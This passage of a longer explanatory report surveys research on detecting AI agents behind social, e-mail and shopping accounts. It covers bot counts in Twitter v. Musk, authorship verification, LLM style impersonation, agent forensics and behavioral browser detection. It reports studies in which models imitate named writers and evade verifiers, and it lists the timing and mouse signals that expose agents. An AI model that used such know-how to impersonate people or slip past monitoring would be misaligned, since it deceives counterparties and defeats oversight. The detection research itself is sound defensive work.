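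Better software can't fully make up for poor labels. *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets* (Hays and Schutzman, 2023) found that very simple rules using a few features did almost as well as the best detectors on most public collections of labelled accounts. The detectors had mostly learned how each collection was put together. If a collection contains spam accounts with few followers and celebrities with millions, a detector can score almost perfectly on it by counting followers, but then misclassify an ordinary person with 30. Hays and Schutzman also found that detectors did poorly on new collections, even after training on several combined. In a similar test described by Yang and colleagues, some detectors did worse than chance.

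### Twitter's figure and Musk's

*An in-depth characterisation of Bots and Humans on Twitter* (2017) cites a 2014 filing in which Twitter estimated that 5 percent of its users were fake or spam accounts. In 2022 the company was still reporting fewer than 5 percent. That year Elon Musk agreed to buy Twitter for $44 billion, then tried to withdraw, claiming among other things that the company had miscounted these accounts. *Twitter v. Musk* (2022), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reproduces Twitter's court filing, which sets out both sides' figures.

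Twitter's percentage referred to "monetizable daily active users", the accounts that logged in on a given day through a website, app or paid product that could earn the company money. Employees reviewed 100 of these accounts a day, or about 9,000 a quarter. Musk's experts ran Botometer on accounts visible in Twitter's stream of public tweets and concluded that a third of them might be false or spam.

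| Estimate | Accounts in the population | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varol and colleagues | English-language accounts with frequent tweets | Bots | 9–15% |
| Twitter | Daily users, including those who only read | False or spam accounts | Under 5% |
| Musk | Accounts visible in the public stream | False or spam accounts, using bot scores | About 33% |

These figures can differ without any of them being wrong. If 30 percent of daily users tweet, a third of those are fake and all other daily users are real, then 10 percent of daily users are fake. The public stream also leaves out accounts that never tweet, including fake followers that people buy to look popular, as Yang told the television station KVIA. Counting bots is also different from counting fake or spam accounts. An automated weather service is a bot that few people would call fake, and a person who posts advertisements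 by hand all day is a spammer but not a bot.

Musk's objection that 100 accounts a day was far too few was weak, because a random sample of 9,000 measures a share of 5 percent to within about half a percentage point. The reviewers' accuracy mattered more. If they had recognized only 24 percent of fake accounts, as the volunteers did in the experiment with newer bots, they would have measured a true share of 20 percent as 4.8 percent. They probably did better, since they could see private account data, but Twitter published its estimate without an error rate, though it warned investors that the real number could be higher.

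Yang told The Independent that Musk's 33 percent figure meant nothing to him because Musk's team hadn't disclosed the threshold it used. Twitter's lawyers pointed out that Botometer had rated Musk's own account as a likely bot earlier that year.

Both sides had money at stake. Twitter earned about $4.5 billion of its $5 billion revenue in 2021 from advertising, and advertisers don't want to pay to reach fake users. Musk alleged that executives' bonuses depended partly on the number of daily users. He said the bonus pool went from 32 percent funded in 2020 to fully funded in 2021 after the company added this measure. Twitter denied the allegations and called them irrelevant. Musk wanted to get out of the purchase after share prices fell, and a serious misstatement in Twitter's filings might have let him.

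Both sides could get a convenient number without inventing data, Twitter by giving borderline accounts the benefit of the doubt and Musk by choosing a low threshold for counting an account as a bot. Musk completed the purchase in October 2022, before a trial could test either figure. The next year Twitter ended researchers' free access to its data, which made it harder for outsiders to check the company's numbers.

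### Accounts run by language models

Botometer's error rates are a poor guide to how well it detects accounts run by language models. The labelled collections behind version 4 date from 2020 or earlier and contain mostly spammers, fake followers and political bots of that period. Yang and colleagues warned in 2024 that bot operators had started using newer AI tools, which made their accounts harder to detect. Researchers still use Botometer scores, as in the 2025 French study and the 2026 study of health misinformation, but those scores can't support a count of AI agents.

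An agent that takes over an established account would be especially hard for Botometer to detect. Profile data was among its most useful evidence, and the agent inherits the owner's profile, followers and years of activity. Botometer may also give a bot score close to the maximum to a real person who opens an account and tweets once.

Anyone counting agents must also decide how to treat accounts that a person and an agent share. Varol and colleagues found it unclear how to label accounts that combined automation with human supervision. If an account manager answers her own mail in the morning and an agent answers it in the afternoon, counting the messages that no person approved makes more sense than classifying the account.

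A company could estimate its detector's error rates by thoroughly investigating a random sample of accounts, including ones the detector did not flag. But this takes a lot of work when agents are rare. If agents run 50 of 10,000 accounts, a random sample of 200 will contain one agent-run account on average, and more than a third of samples will contain none.

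## E-mail and chat correspondents who no longer write their own messages

When an AI agent takes over an account manager's e-mail, her employer's security staff have everything she has ever sent, while her customers see only the messages they receive. Most research therefore studies how employers can detect the agent. This research began with work on hackers who used one employee's account to deceive others.

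### Phishing from hijacked staff accounts

In lateral phishing, a hacker takes over an employee's account and uses it to send malicious messages to people who trust the address. In *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019) studied 113 million e-mails that employees of 92 organizations sent in 2018, and found 154 hijacked accounts. Of the 69 organizations they picked at random from a security company's customers, 10 (about 14 percent) suffered at least one such attack in seven months.

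The detector relies mainly on the number of recipients and the popularity of the linked websites, and little on the sender's habits. Those two features account for about three quarters of the total weight. The detector also checks how closely the recipient list resembles any that employees wrote to in the past month, and looks for about 150 phrases common in phishing.

The detector caught 96 of 110 known attacks, or 87 percent, in 87 million later e-mails and raised 316 false alarms. That is fewer than four false alarms per million e-mails, but attacks were so rare that only 23 percent of the detector's alerts were correct. The true detection rate is probably lower than 87 percent, since the 110 attacks include only those that someone reported or that one of the researchers' detectors found.

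This detector would miss an agent that answers the account manager's usual customers, because the agent writes to few people at a time and has no reason to link to strange websites. The time of day might not help either. Only 18 of the 180 attacks in the full data came outside the owner's range of sending hours for the previous month. Another 15 came from accounts that had sent nothing in that previous month.

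### Comparing each e-mail with the sender's habits

Stringhini and Thonnard (2014), in *That Ain't You*, describe a system that depends much more on habits. IdentityMailer, like COMPA, compares each message with the sender's own past, but it does so before the e-mail leaves the company. It examines three kinds of habit:

- **Writing:** how often the sender uses each letter, punctuation mark and function word (a grammatical word such as "although" or "for"), and whether she writes "don't" or "do not".
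- **Composition:** the hour and weekday, whether she adds a signature or quotes the earlier message, and which websites she links to.
- **Interaction:** whom she writes to and whom she copies in.

A classifier then learns which habits distinguish her from other people. Not writing on Sundays does little to distinguish her if nobody else at the company writes then either.

Stringhini and Thonnard tested IdentityMailer on 126,075 e-mails from 148 employees of Enron, an energy company whose mail became public after its collapse. Its error rates depended heavily on how many e-mails a person had already sent.

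| E-mails in the sender's record | Other people's e-mails caught | Sender's own e-mails wrongly flagged | Wrongly flagged using writing habits alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 1 in 12 | 22% |
| 8,000 | 96% | 1 in 58 | 9.8% |

Ho and colleagues call false positive rates of 1 to 10 percent "untenable in practice". If a company's staff send 10,000 e-mails a day, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 12 would raise more than 800 false alarms a day, while Ho and colleagues' own detector would raise about one a month.

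Stringhini and Thonnard make false alarms easy for the sender to clear. When IdentityMailer flags an e-mail, it sends a code to the sender's phone, and the e-mail goes out once she enters the code. If she sends 33 e-mails a day, which they consider typical, she would enter two or three codes a day with 1,000 e-mails on record and about one every two days with 8,000.

This works against a thief who doesn't have the phone, but it would backfire if the owner had delegated her mail to an agent. Once the owner enters the code, IdentityMailer treats the alarm as a mistake and adds the e-mail to her profile. An account manager could confirm her agent's first few messages, and her profile would then include the agent's habits, as it would in COMPA. Stringhini and Thonnard noticed a similar problem with executives' assistants, who set off alarms when they write on the executives' behalf. They suggest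 giving the account a profile for each person who uses it.

The tests also give little evidence of how well IdentityMailer would catch an agent doing ordinary business, because the attack e-mails were spam and phishing from other sources, which the researchers relabelled as coming from Enron employees. When they altered these e-mails to match the victim's busiest hour, favorite contact and 20 most common words, the detection rate for people with 1,000 e-mails on record fell from about 90 to 82 percent.

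### How authorship verification works

Customers can't see most of these habits, but they can examine the text. Authorship verification uses writing style to judge whether two texts have the same author. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) gives the example of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife Debbie on a trip around the world and e-mailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He deliberately copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists found that he put them in different grammatical positions.

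An automated method starts by turning each text into a list of numbers, such as how often certain words and punctuation marks occur. It then measures the distance between the lists. A common choice is cosine distance, which for two lists $u$ and $v$ is

$$d(u,v)=1-\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $u\cdot v$ means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results, and $\lVert u\rVert$ is the square root of $u\cdot u$. The distance is 0 when the features occur in the same proportions. The hypothetical example below uses three features, counted per 1,000 words.

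| | Semicolons | "However" | Exclamation marks | Distance from old e-mails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old e-mails | 6 | 2 | 3 | |
| New message A | 5 | 2 | 4 | 0.02 |
| New message B | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.40 |

Real methods use hundreds of features or a learned representation, which is a set of numbers that a neural network produces from a text. Developers train the network on texts by many people until it produces similar numbers for texts by the same author.

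The last step is to choose a threshold, using texts whose authors are known. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) did this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, with Amazon reviews of about 700 words and a learned representation called LUAR. Pairs of reviews by the same person were 0.197 apart on average, and pairs by different people 0.371. The threshold that best separated the two groups was 0.265, so they judged any pair further apart to have different authors. The two groups overlap, so some pairs by the same person are as far apart as some pairs by different people.

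Forensic linguists often prefer to report the strength of the evidence instead of a yes or no. They use the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the measured distance is under each explanation:

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{distance}\mid\text{same author})}{P(\text{distance}\mid\text{different authors})}$$

A ratio of 10 multiplies the odds that the account manager wrote the message by 10, whatever they were before.

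Those earlier odds matter because verification makes many errors. Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, trained a verifier that was 88.9 percent accurate on pairs of Enron e-mails. Suppose it is equally accurate on same-author and different-author pairs and checks one e-mail per account. If 1 in 200 accounts is agent-run, only about 4 percent of the accounts it flags will be agent-run, even if every agent's writing differs from the account owner's as much as another person's would.

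### Short messages, new topics and bad days

Business e-mails are often too short for this method. According to research cited by Stringhini and Thonnard, reliable results require at least about 250 words, but 78 percent of the Enron e-mails were shorter than that, and half were under 100 words. An investigator can join many short messages into one long text, as Zeng and Nini did with tweets, but this makes an agent's writing harder to detect if it wrote only some of the messages.

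*Compromised account detection using authorship verification* (Farazmanesh, Foroutan and Jalaly Bidgoly, 2022) reports 89 percent accuracy in spotting hijacked Twitter accounts from a single new post. The data covered only ten hijacked accounts and ten healthy ones. It also included hashtags and links, so the accuracy may reflect what hackers post about rather than how they write.

In e-mail too, a change of topic can look like a change of author. A message about a late shipment shares few words with one about a price list, even if the same person wrote both. In *Can Large Language Models Identify Authorship?* (Huang, Chen and Shu, 2024), GPT-4 compared two film reviews by one author and attributed them to different authors because the films were of different kinds. It gave the right answer when the prompt told it to ignore topic and listed features to examine, such as punctuation and misspellings.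 Another remedy is masking, which replaces nouns, verbs and other content words with grammatical labels and keeps the function words and punctuation.

Huang and colleagues also found that language models tended to label any two texts as having different authors, unless the test contained equal numbers of same-author and different-author pairs. A buyer who pastes two of the account manager's e-mails into a chatbot and asks whether she wrote both may therefore get a false alarm.

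None of these studies measured the effect of mood, but Stringhini and Thonnard expect false alarms when someone works late on a deadline or sends a chatty personal e-mail from a work account. Anger or haste probably causes them too. It helps to compare a message with the sender's older ones on the same subject, for example a curt message about a missed payment with her earlier messages about missed payments.

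### Finding when the style changed

With eight years of e-mail, an investigator can look for a change point, the date after which the messages differ from those before it. One method gives each message a score $x_i$, such as its distance from a fixed sample of her early e-mails. It then tries every possible date and picks the one that best splits the scores into two groups. For $n$ messages, this is the split after message $k$ that minimizes

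$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}(x_i-\bar{x}_{\text{before}})^2+\sum_{i=k+1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x}_{\text{after}})^2$$

where the two averages are those of the scores on either side of the split.

Averaging scores over many messages makes small changes visible. If the scores of single messages typically vary by 0.05, a shift of 0.03 is impossible to see in any one of them. The average of 25 unrelated messages varies by only about 0.01, so the same shift is easy to see. Messages from one busy week are related, though, and a single project can shift all their scores in the same direction.

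The method always finds a best date, even if nothing changed. To check the result, the investigator can shuffle the messages many times and count how often a shuffled order gives an equally good split. A slow drift in her style over eight years would also pass this check, so plotting the scores helps show whether the change was sudden or gradual.

Published tests of style-change detection mostly concern a harder problem, finding where one author stops and another starts within a short text. In *Better Call Claude*, Römisch, Gorovaia and colleagues (2025) asked language models to mark changes of author between sentences in Reddit discussions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores about 0.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 on the easy discussions but only 0.66 on the hard ones, where the author often changed between sentences with similar meanings. It made more errors when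 it reported more changes, which Römisch and colleagues take as a sign that it reported too many.

A clear change point could mean that the account manager has moved to a new job, started using a writing assistant or handed her mail to an agent. A new job should change her topics and contacts more than her use of function words. A writing assistant may change her long e-mails but not the quick replies she types on her phone. If these replies and the delays before them change too, an agent becomes more likely, although some phones also suggest one-line replies.

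### Whether a model can keep the old style

An agent with access to the mailbox could also imitate the account manager well enough to leave no change point. Zeng and Nini had GPT-4o rewrite texts in the style of particular people, using samples of those people's e-mails, text messages or tweets. They tried four kinds of prompt, from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several versions and voted on the best. Six verification methods rejected most of the imitations, and the elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Confidence in the verdicts was lowest for e-mail. Wang and colleagues likewise found that models imitated e-mail and news better than blogs and forum posts.

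Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than they rejected texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this to the model using a wider range of words than people do, and say two of the neural methods may have been partly detecting machine-written text. That would help catch an agent, but such methods might also reject messages that a person wrote and a model only polished, as detectors of AI text do.

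Gupta and Ishihara tested six models available in January 2026. They gave each model three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and had it write a new one on a different topic. They did this for 100 reviewers and counted an imitation as successful if it fell below the 0.265 threshold.

| Model | Successful imitations |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.5% |
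| GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% |

Gemini did best largely by copying. For each kind of prompt, its reviews contained about 700 sentences that exactly matched the samples, compared with 58 exact matches between the reviewers' own texts. An investigator who had the old messages could spot this in a long review. It would be harder to notice in routine business mail, because people send sentences like "Please find the invoice attached" hundreds of times.

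The 100 reviewers were unusually consistent writers, and most models imitated the more consistent ones more closely. IdentityMailer also worked best for people with steady habits. People whose accounts are easiest to monitor may therefore also be the easiest to imitate.

These results probably understate what a determined imitator can do. Gupta and Ishihara cite a 2025 study by Alperin and colleagues in which more strategic attacks with open models fooled verifiers up to 78 percent of the time. Neither Gupta and Ishihara nor Zeng and Nini retrained a model on one person's writing, as someone with eight years of that person's e-mail could.

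### Identifying the agent from conversation

Another approach is to look for signs of a particular agent instead of signs that the account manager has gone. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) do this in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents* using only conversation, without access to the agent's model or its system prompt (the standing instructions from its owner). Their "detective" is a language model that chats with the agent about ordinary matters, such as customer support or a negotiation. It avoids trick questions and strange strings of text, which might alert whoever runs the agent.

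White and colleagues generated 240,000 conversations with agents built from six models and 40 system prompts. Using word patterns and style, a classifier identified the model with 98 percent accuracy from a few turns of conversation. But the classifier could only choose among those six models, so it would have named one of them even if a person had been answering.

They also trained a system to judge whether two conversations came from the same agent, including agents it had never seen. This task was harder because the agents in each test pair shared a model and could differ only in their system prompts. With one conversation from each agent, the AUROC was 0.77. At one setting, the system recognized 37 percent of matching pairs and wrongly matched just under 10 percent of the others. With 50 conversations from each agent, the AUROC rose to 0.94, and the system recognized 76 percent of matching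 pairs and wrongly matched 7 percent of the others.

The method also worked outside the laboratory. On customer-service assistants from five airlines, it reached an AUROC of 0.87 from single conversations, after the researchers removed airline names and other giveaways. On conversations with suspected scammers, it reached 0.96, but the score fell when the researchers removed messages the scammers had repeated. The paper gives the lower score as 0.81 in one place and 0.87 in another.

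A manufacturer could use such a system to check whether the "account managers" at two suppliers are the same agent, or whether the agent behind a known support chat has changed. White and colleagues did not test whether it can distinguish a person from an agent. The nearest evidence is from Gupta and Ishihara, who studied long reviews rather than short business chats. They trained classifiers to sort the reviews into seven groups, one for people and one for each of six models. The classifiers correctly labeled more than 95 percent of the human reviews but often labeled Gemini's as human.

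### Checks outside the conversation

A buyer who still has doubts can ask the account manager through a channel that whoever controls the mailbox is unlikely to control as well. Security staff recommend this kind of check, called an out-of-band check, because a hacker can answer replies sent to the mailbox. In Ho and colleagues' data, 107 of the hijacked accounts received replies to their phishing messages, and in 27 cases the hacker wrote back with reassurance such as "Yes I sent it to you".

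The simplest check is to call the account manager at a number the buyer already had, such as one from an old contract or business card. If she has never heard of the order, someone else probably sent it. If she confirms it, she approves of the order, but she may have told an agent to write the message. Asking why she changed the delivery date or how she arrived at the price reveals more. She can read the e-mails while she talks, but reasons that don't appear in them suggest that she made the decision. The voice on the phone could also be an agent's, particularly if her employer has replaced her, so a meeting in person is stronger evidence.

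IdentityMailer's verification code has a similar limit. A correct code shows that someone with the account owner's phone let the e-mail go out, but not who wrote it.

The buyer can also ask about something he and the account manager experienced together but never wrote down, such as what went wrong at lunch during a factory visit. Suppose she would remember it 80 percent of the time and an agent would guess right 5 percent of the time. A right answer is then 16 times as likely from her as from an agent, while a wrong one is 4.75 times as likely from an agent. If the buyer thought the chances were even, a wrong answer raises the probability of an agent to 83 percent. If he had no particular suspicion and only 1 in 200 such accounts is agent-run, it raises the probability to just 2 percent, because she is much more likely to have forgotten the lunch than to have been replaced by an agent.

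The question fails if the experience was recorded, for instance in an automatic transcript of the conversation. An agent can also pass the question to the account manager and send back her answer. A correct answer would then show that she can still be reached, though she may not have read any of the other e-mails.

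## Laboratory tests that tell browser agents from people by typing and mouse movement

Suppose the account manager e-mails the manufacturer and also logs in to its ordering site to confirm delivery dates and update prices. A small program on the page can record how she types, scrolls and moves the mouse. These records could help the manufacturer work out whether an agent is using the site, which agent it is, or whether the visitor is still the person who logged in last month. Answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. If a colleague borrows her login, for example, the visitor is human but is not the account manager.

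### What a website can record

A browser reports to the page when each key is pressed and released. The time between the two is the hold time, and the time from releasing one key to pressing the next is the gap. The browser also reports the pointer's position as it moves, mouse button presses and releases, and how far the page scrolls. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) recorded the pointer's position up to about 60 times a second. An employer can collect similar data on a company laptop, as Amazon did when delayed keystrokes exposed a remote worker abroad.

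The site also collects data on the visitor's computer and software. A browser fingerprint combines properties such as the browser version, screen resolution and installed fonts into a nearly unique identifier. A TLS fingerprint comes from the first message a browser sends to open an encrypted connection, which lists the encryption methods the browser supports. The list and its order depend on the software. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, distinguished six agents from people and from one another using traits like these, without behavioral data.

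Browser fingerprints are less useful for detecting an agent that runs on its owner's computer. Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, found that three agents running on the same Mac had identical fingerprints, because the fingerprint mostly described the Mac. If the account manager lets an agent work in her usual browser, the fingerprint will mostly describe the computer she has used to visit the site for years.

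### How agents click and type

A browser agent works in a loop. Its software sends the model the current page, the model chooses an action such as clicking "Confirm", and automation software such as Playwright carries out the action in the browser. The loop then repeats with the changed page.

Some agents read a page's code, some read its accessibility tree (a simplified list of buttons, links and text boxes that browsers also provide for screen readers), and others look at screenshots. An agent that reads the code can find a button far down the page at once, while one that relies on screenshots may have to scroll to it. Kang and colleagues built a page with a button that appeared only when the pointer hovered over a panel. Of the six agents they tested, only AutoGen and Browser Use, which both read the page's structure, clicked the button.

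Wang and colleagues recorded how seven agents entered text. ChatGPT Agent, Atlas and Comet pasted it, and Claude for Chrome normally filled in the field without pressing any keys. Browser Use held each key for about 10 milliseconds and waited 5 milliseconds before pressing the next, or about 65 characters a second, compared with about ten for a fast typist. People's timing also varied much more from key to key, and they often pressed a key before releasing the previous one.

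All seven agents made the pointer jump to each button and clicked immediately, whereas people moved it across the page, leaving a trail of positions. The agents often scrolled in jumps too.

Not all the agents that Kang and colleagues tested behaved this way. Their ChatGPT and Claude agents moved the pointer from one target to the next and typed character by character. Skyvern, an open-source agent, pressed no keys, although it had typed up to 20 characters of each text in the other study. The two teams used different versions or products with similar names, so a description of how "the ChatGPT agent" types can quickly go out of date.

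### Agents and people doing the same tasks

For their main experiment, Wang and colleagues built a website where visitors booked a flight, went shopping and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 visits, and 56 undergraduates supplied another 546. The researchers trained a classifier on 80 percent of the visits and had it sort the rest into eight groups, one for people and one for each agent. They report the F1 score, which combines precision with the detection rate:

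$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{detection rate}}{\text{precision}+\text{detection rate}}$$

A score of 1 means no mistakes. Across the eight groups, the classifier averaged 0.82 with browser fingerprints alone, 0.999 with behavior alone and 1.000 with both.

The classifier did worse on unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers trained it on two of the tasks and tested it on the remaining one, it scored between 0.63 and 0.80 using behavior alone. Adding browser fingerprints raised this to between 0.93 and 0.97. The scores count confusing two agents as a mistake, just like confusing an agent with a person, so they don't show how many students the classifier would have flagged. But they suggest the manufacturer would need to train a detector on the tasks people do on its own site.

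Kang and colleagues sent six agents through seven test pages 30 times each and asked 30 volunteers to visit the same pages. Their classifier identified every agent and every person correctly from behavior. In tests that also included simple web crawlers, it was right 86 percent of the time using the timing of requests to the server, 82 percent using the headers that a browser sends with each request, and 77 percent using TLS fingerprints.

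To protect the volunteers' privacy, the researchers had them use a laptop owned by the research team, so the network data may have identified that laptop rather than people in general. When the researchers removed the features most likely to reveal a particular computer, the F1 score for recognizing people from TLS data fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The behavioral results stayed perfect, but the test included only 30 people. A detector that wrongly flags 10 percent of people would still have about a 1 in 24 chance of making no mistakes in a group that small.

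Wang and colleagues also tried free blocking tools from Cloudflare, a company that protects many websites. The tools stopped only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because it identifies itself to websites. The free tools mainly target known AI crawlers, so this result is weak evidence of how well Cloudflare's paid products would work.

### Identifying the model behind an agent

A site operator who has identified a visitor as an agent may also want to know which model controls it. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) connected 14 language models to the same automation software and gave them 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. They recorded no people because they assumed the operator had already identified the visitor as an agent.

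The best type of classifier tested used 41 measures of the agents' actions and timing. Its average F1 score was between 0.73 and 0.79 on the four sets of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for random guessing. Its F1 score for the most recognizable model was about 0.96. The most useful measures were of timing, such as how much the pauses between actions varied and how long the agent took to begin.

These patterns depended heavily on the automation software. When the researchers trained classifiers on six models running in one program and tested them on the same models in another, scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, about the level of guessing. Training on both programs brought scores back to between 0.74 and 0.81. Changing websites also lowered the scores, to 0.30 for classifiers trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon, and to 0.26 for the reverse.

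Some models that visit a website will also be new to its classifier. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether the classifier could recognize a model as unfamiliar. The AUROC ranged from 0.38, which is worse than chance, to 0.84, and was above 0.60 for most models. Deliberate imitation or disguise further lowers the accuracy of behavioral detectors, although retraining can restore much of it.

### What gave the agents away

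In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026), Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues looked for the fewest behavioral features that would identify an agent. They recorded 1,025 sessions in which Claude operated a browser through Playwright on ten kinds of task, such as filling in forms and reading Wikipedia. Their human data came from a public collection of more than 14,000 sessions in which people solved CAPTCHAs. They also simulated simple bots.

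Detectors trained only on people and simple bots often failed to detect agents. Three of the four tested classified 30 to 39 percent of agent sessions as human. After the researchers added agents as a separate group, three types of classifier detected every agent in 30 runs.

The researchers had expected a pause-think-act rhythm to distinguish agents from people. An agent waits while its model processes the page and selects its next actions, then carries them out in a burst, so the gaps between actions should be either very short or rather long. Four of the study's 17 features measured this rhythm, including how much the gaps varied and how long the agent waited before its first action.

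To see which features mattered, Choudhary and colleagues removed them one at a time. At each step they dropped the feature whose removal hurt the classifier's performance least, as long as the classifier still caught every agent. All four rhythm features were gone by the tenth step. The last two remaining were mouse-movement events per second and the standard deviation of click durations. The hypothetical sessions below show how these two features differ between a person and an agent.

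| | Duration of five clicks, in milliseconds | Standard deviation | Mouse-movement events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 84, 131, 102, 147, 95 | 23 | 15 |
| Agent | 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.2 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

A person holds the mouse button down for a slightly different time at each click, while Playwright sends the press and release almost together, with nearly the same delay every time. Playwright also produces few movement events, because no one is moving a mouse. When the researchers also removed click duration, leaving only the mouse-event rate, the classifier caught just 70 percent of ordinary agent sessions.

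They concluded that they were detecting automation software and not the model's reasoning. If an update changed how Playwright delivers clicks, a detector might suddenly stop working, even though the same model was still confirming delivery dates in the account manager's name. A person who writes a simple script to fill in a weekly form might also leave the same traces without using a language model.

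Choudhary and colleagues' classifier succeeded without the rhythm features, perhaps because this data contained easier signals. Agents may still have a rhythm, since pauses were among the best clues for telling models apart in *Known By Their Actions*.

Those signals may have been unusually easy to find because the people and agents were doing different tasks. The people were solving CAPTCHAs, which takes almost constant mouse movement, while the agents were doing things like reading articles, during which a person may hardly touch the mouse. Choudhary and colleagues repeated the test without typing, scrolling and other features that could reveal the task, and still caught every agent. But the rate of mouse events also depends on the task. *FP-Agent* provides better evidence because its students and agents did the same tasks, and the agents still left no pointer trail.

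A high detection rate can be meaningless by itself. In the same study, a classifier that used only the straightness of the pointer's path caught 100 percent of agents, but only because it labelled every session as an agent. Its precision was therefore 33 percent, the share of agents in the test.

### Checking that it is still the same person

None of these experiments tested whether a visitor was the same person as last month. Continuous authentication is designed to check this, using behavioral biometrics throughout a session instead of verifying identity only at login. The system stores a sample of the account owner's typing, called a template, and keeps comparing it with the current user's typing. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the system can ask the user to log in again.

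A stricter threshold catches more impostors but also rejects genuine users more often. Researchers therefore often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the share of impostors accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. *Deep Learning Based Behavioral Drift Modeling for Continuous Biometric Authentication* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 10 percent when people type whatever they like. At a threshold that accepted 5 percent of impostors, its system rejected 16.5 percent of genuine users.

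These error rates are too high for a large company to act on a single alarm. In the earlier example of 10,000 accounts, 50 of them run by agents, if the system catches agents as often as it catches human impostors, one check of every account would flag about 48 agents and 1,640 innocent people, so about 3 percent of the alarms would be correct.

Typing also changes with time. Parkinson, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Template Ageing and Longitudinal Verification in Fixed-Text Keystroke Dynamics*, had 85 people type 40 passwords four times each in weekly sessions over eight weeks. Across four methods of matching typing to a template, the equal error rate ranged from 15 to 27 percent for typing from the same week as the template, and from 26 to 37 percent for typing from seven weeks later.

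Real systems use stricter settings than the equal error rate. *Multimodal User Authentication via Keystroke-Triggered Fusion of Glove-Based Finger Pressure* (2026) describes accepting only 0.1 percent of impostors as the setting for actual use. At that setting, the four methods that Parkinson and colleagues tested rejected between 94 and 99 percent of genuine attempts. Passwords of 6 to 12 characters provide little typing data, and these error rates are higher than those in many other studies. Still, they show how much a same-day test can overstate the accuracy of a system that has to recognize someone months later.

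Parkinson and colleagues recommend updating the template regularly. But if an agent has already taken over, the new template will describe the agent, as happened with the posting profiles in COMPA. The company could avoid this by updating the template only after the employee has typed a sample in person.

These error rates may not apply to an agent, which differs from a typical impostor. An agent that types 65 characters a second should be much easier to distinguish from the account manager than a colleague would be. One that pastes its text leaves no typing to compare, though the lack of keystrokes is itself unusual for someone who has always typed. If the account manager has delegated the work to the agent, she can log in for it when the system asks for a new login, just as she could enter IdentityMailer's code.

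Broader browsing habits may be more stable than typing. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Crichton and colleagues of more than 150,000 people over two years that found these habits highly distinctive and slow to change. But an agent doing the account manager's usual work may visit much the same pages she did.

### From volunteers to millions of visitors

Companies already use behavioral detection outside the laboratory. Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026) announced Precursor, a program that evaluates visitors' behavior throughout a session, available to customers from July 13, 2026. *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet*, by Lee and Elmore of Cloudflare, reports that Precursor made 206 million evaluations across 73,438 sites in 24 hours, but gives no error rates.

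The laboratory studies tested too few human sessions to establish the missing error rates. A website with a million human visits a day would wrongly flag 100 of them even if its false positive rate were 1 in 10,000. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, researchers would need about 30,000 independent human sessions with no false positives. Wang and colleagues tested their classifier on about 110 human visits, all by students at one university. Choudhary and colleagues had a large collection but tested only about 154 human sessions in each run.

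People who use assistive technology could be especially likely to trigger false alarms. A blind person with a screen reader may fill in a whole form by keyboard without moving the mouse. Someone who dictates may enter a sentence all at once, much like an agent that pastes text. None of the four agent studies reports results for such users.

Even a small number of people using assistive technology could account for most of a detector's mistakes. Suppose a site has 100,000 visits a day, 1,000 by agents and 1,000 by people using assistive technology. If the detector catches every agent, wrongly flags half of the people using assistive technology and makes no other mistakes, its precision is 67 percent, and all 500 people it wrongly flags need assistive technology to use the site. Allowing people to confirm their identity in another way would reduce the harm, provided the alternative is not a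 visual puzzle.

In the experiments, either a person or an agent controlled each session from beginning to end. But Lee and Elmore report that behavior on real sites often shifts from human to agent and back within a session, as when a shopper chooses the goods and an agent handles the checkout.

Averages over a whole session can hide such a handover. Suppose the account manager uses the ordering site for nine minutes, producing 15 mouse-movement events a second, and an agent then takes over for one minute and produces 0.2 a second. The session average is 13.5 events a second, which looks human.

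Examining short stretches of activity separately would reveal the change, but would leave less data for each decision. In *FP-Agent*, accuracy leveled off only after about a minute using both behavior and browser fingerprints, and after about three minutes using behavior alone. But an agent that confirms one delivery date may finish in a few seconds.

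## Amazon v. Perplexity: an AI assistant inside customers' accounts

Amazon has had to detect browser agents in its own store, and it sued the AI company Perplexity over one of them. Perplexity launched Comet, a web browser similar to Chrome, in July 2025. The agent is Comet's optional Assistant, which carries out tasks for the user. A customer logged in to Amazon can ask the Assistant to find and buy a pack of batteries, and it will do so inside the customer's account, with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

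### The block and the lawsuit

The two companies had already argued about shopping agents. In November 2024 Perplexity was buying goods for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. It stopped when Amazon objected. Amazon's lawyer Kaba wrote in *Demand to Cease and Desist* (2025) that Perplexity also agreed to keep agents out of the store until the companies had settled on terms.

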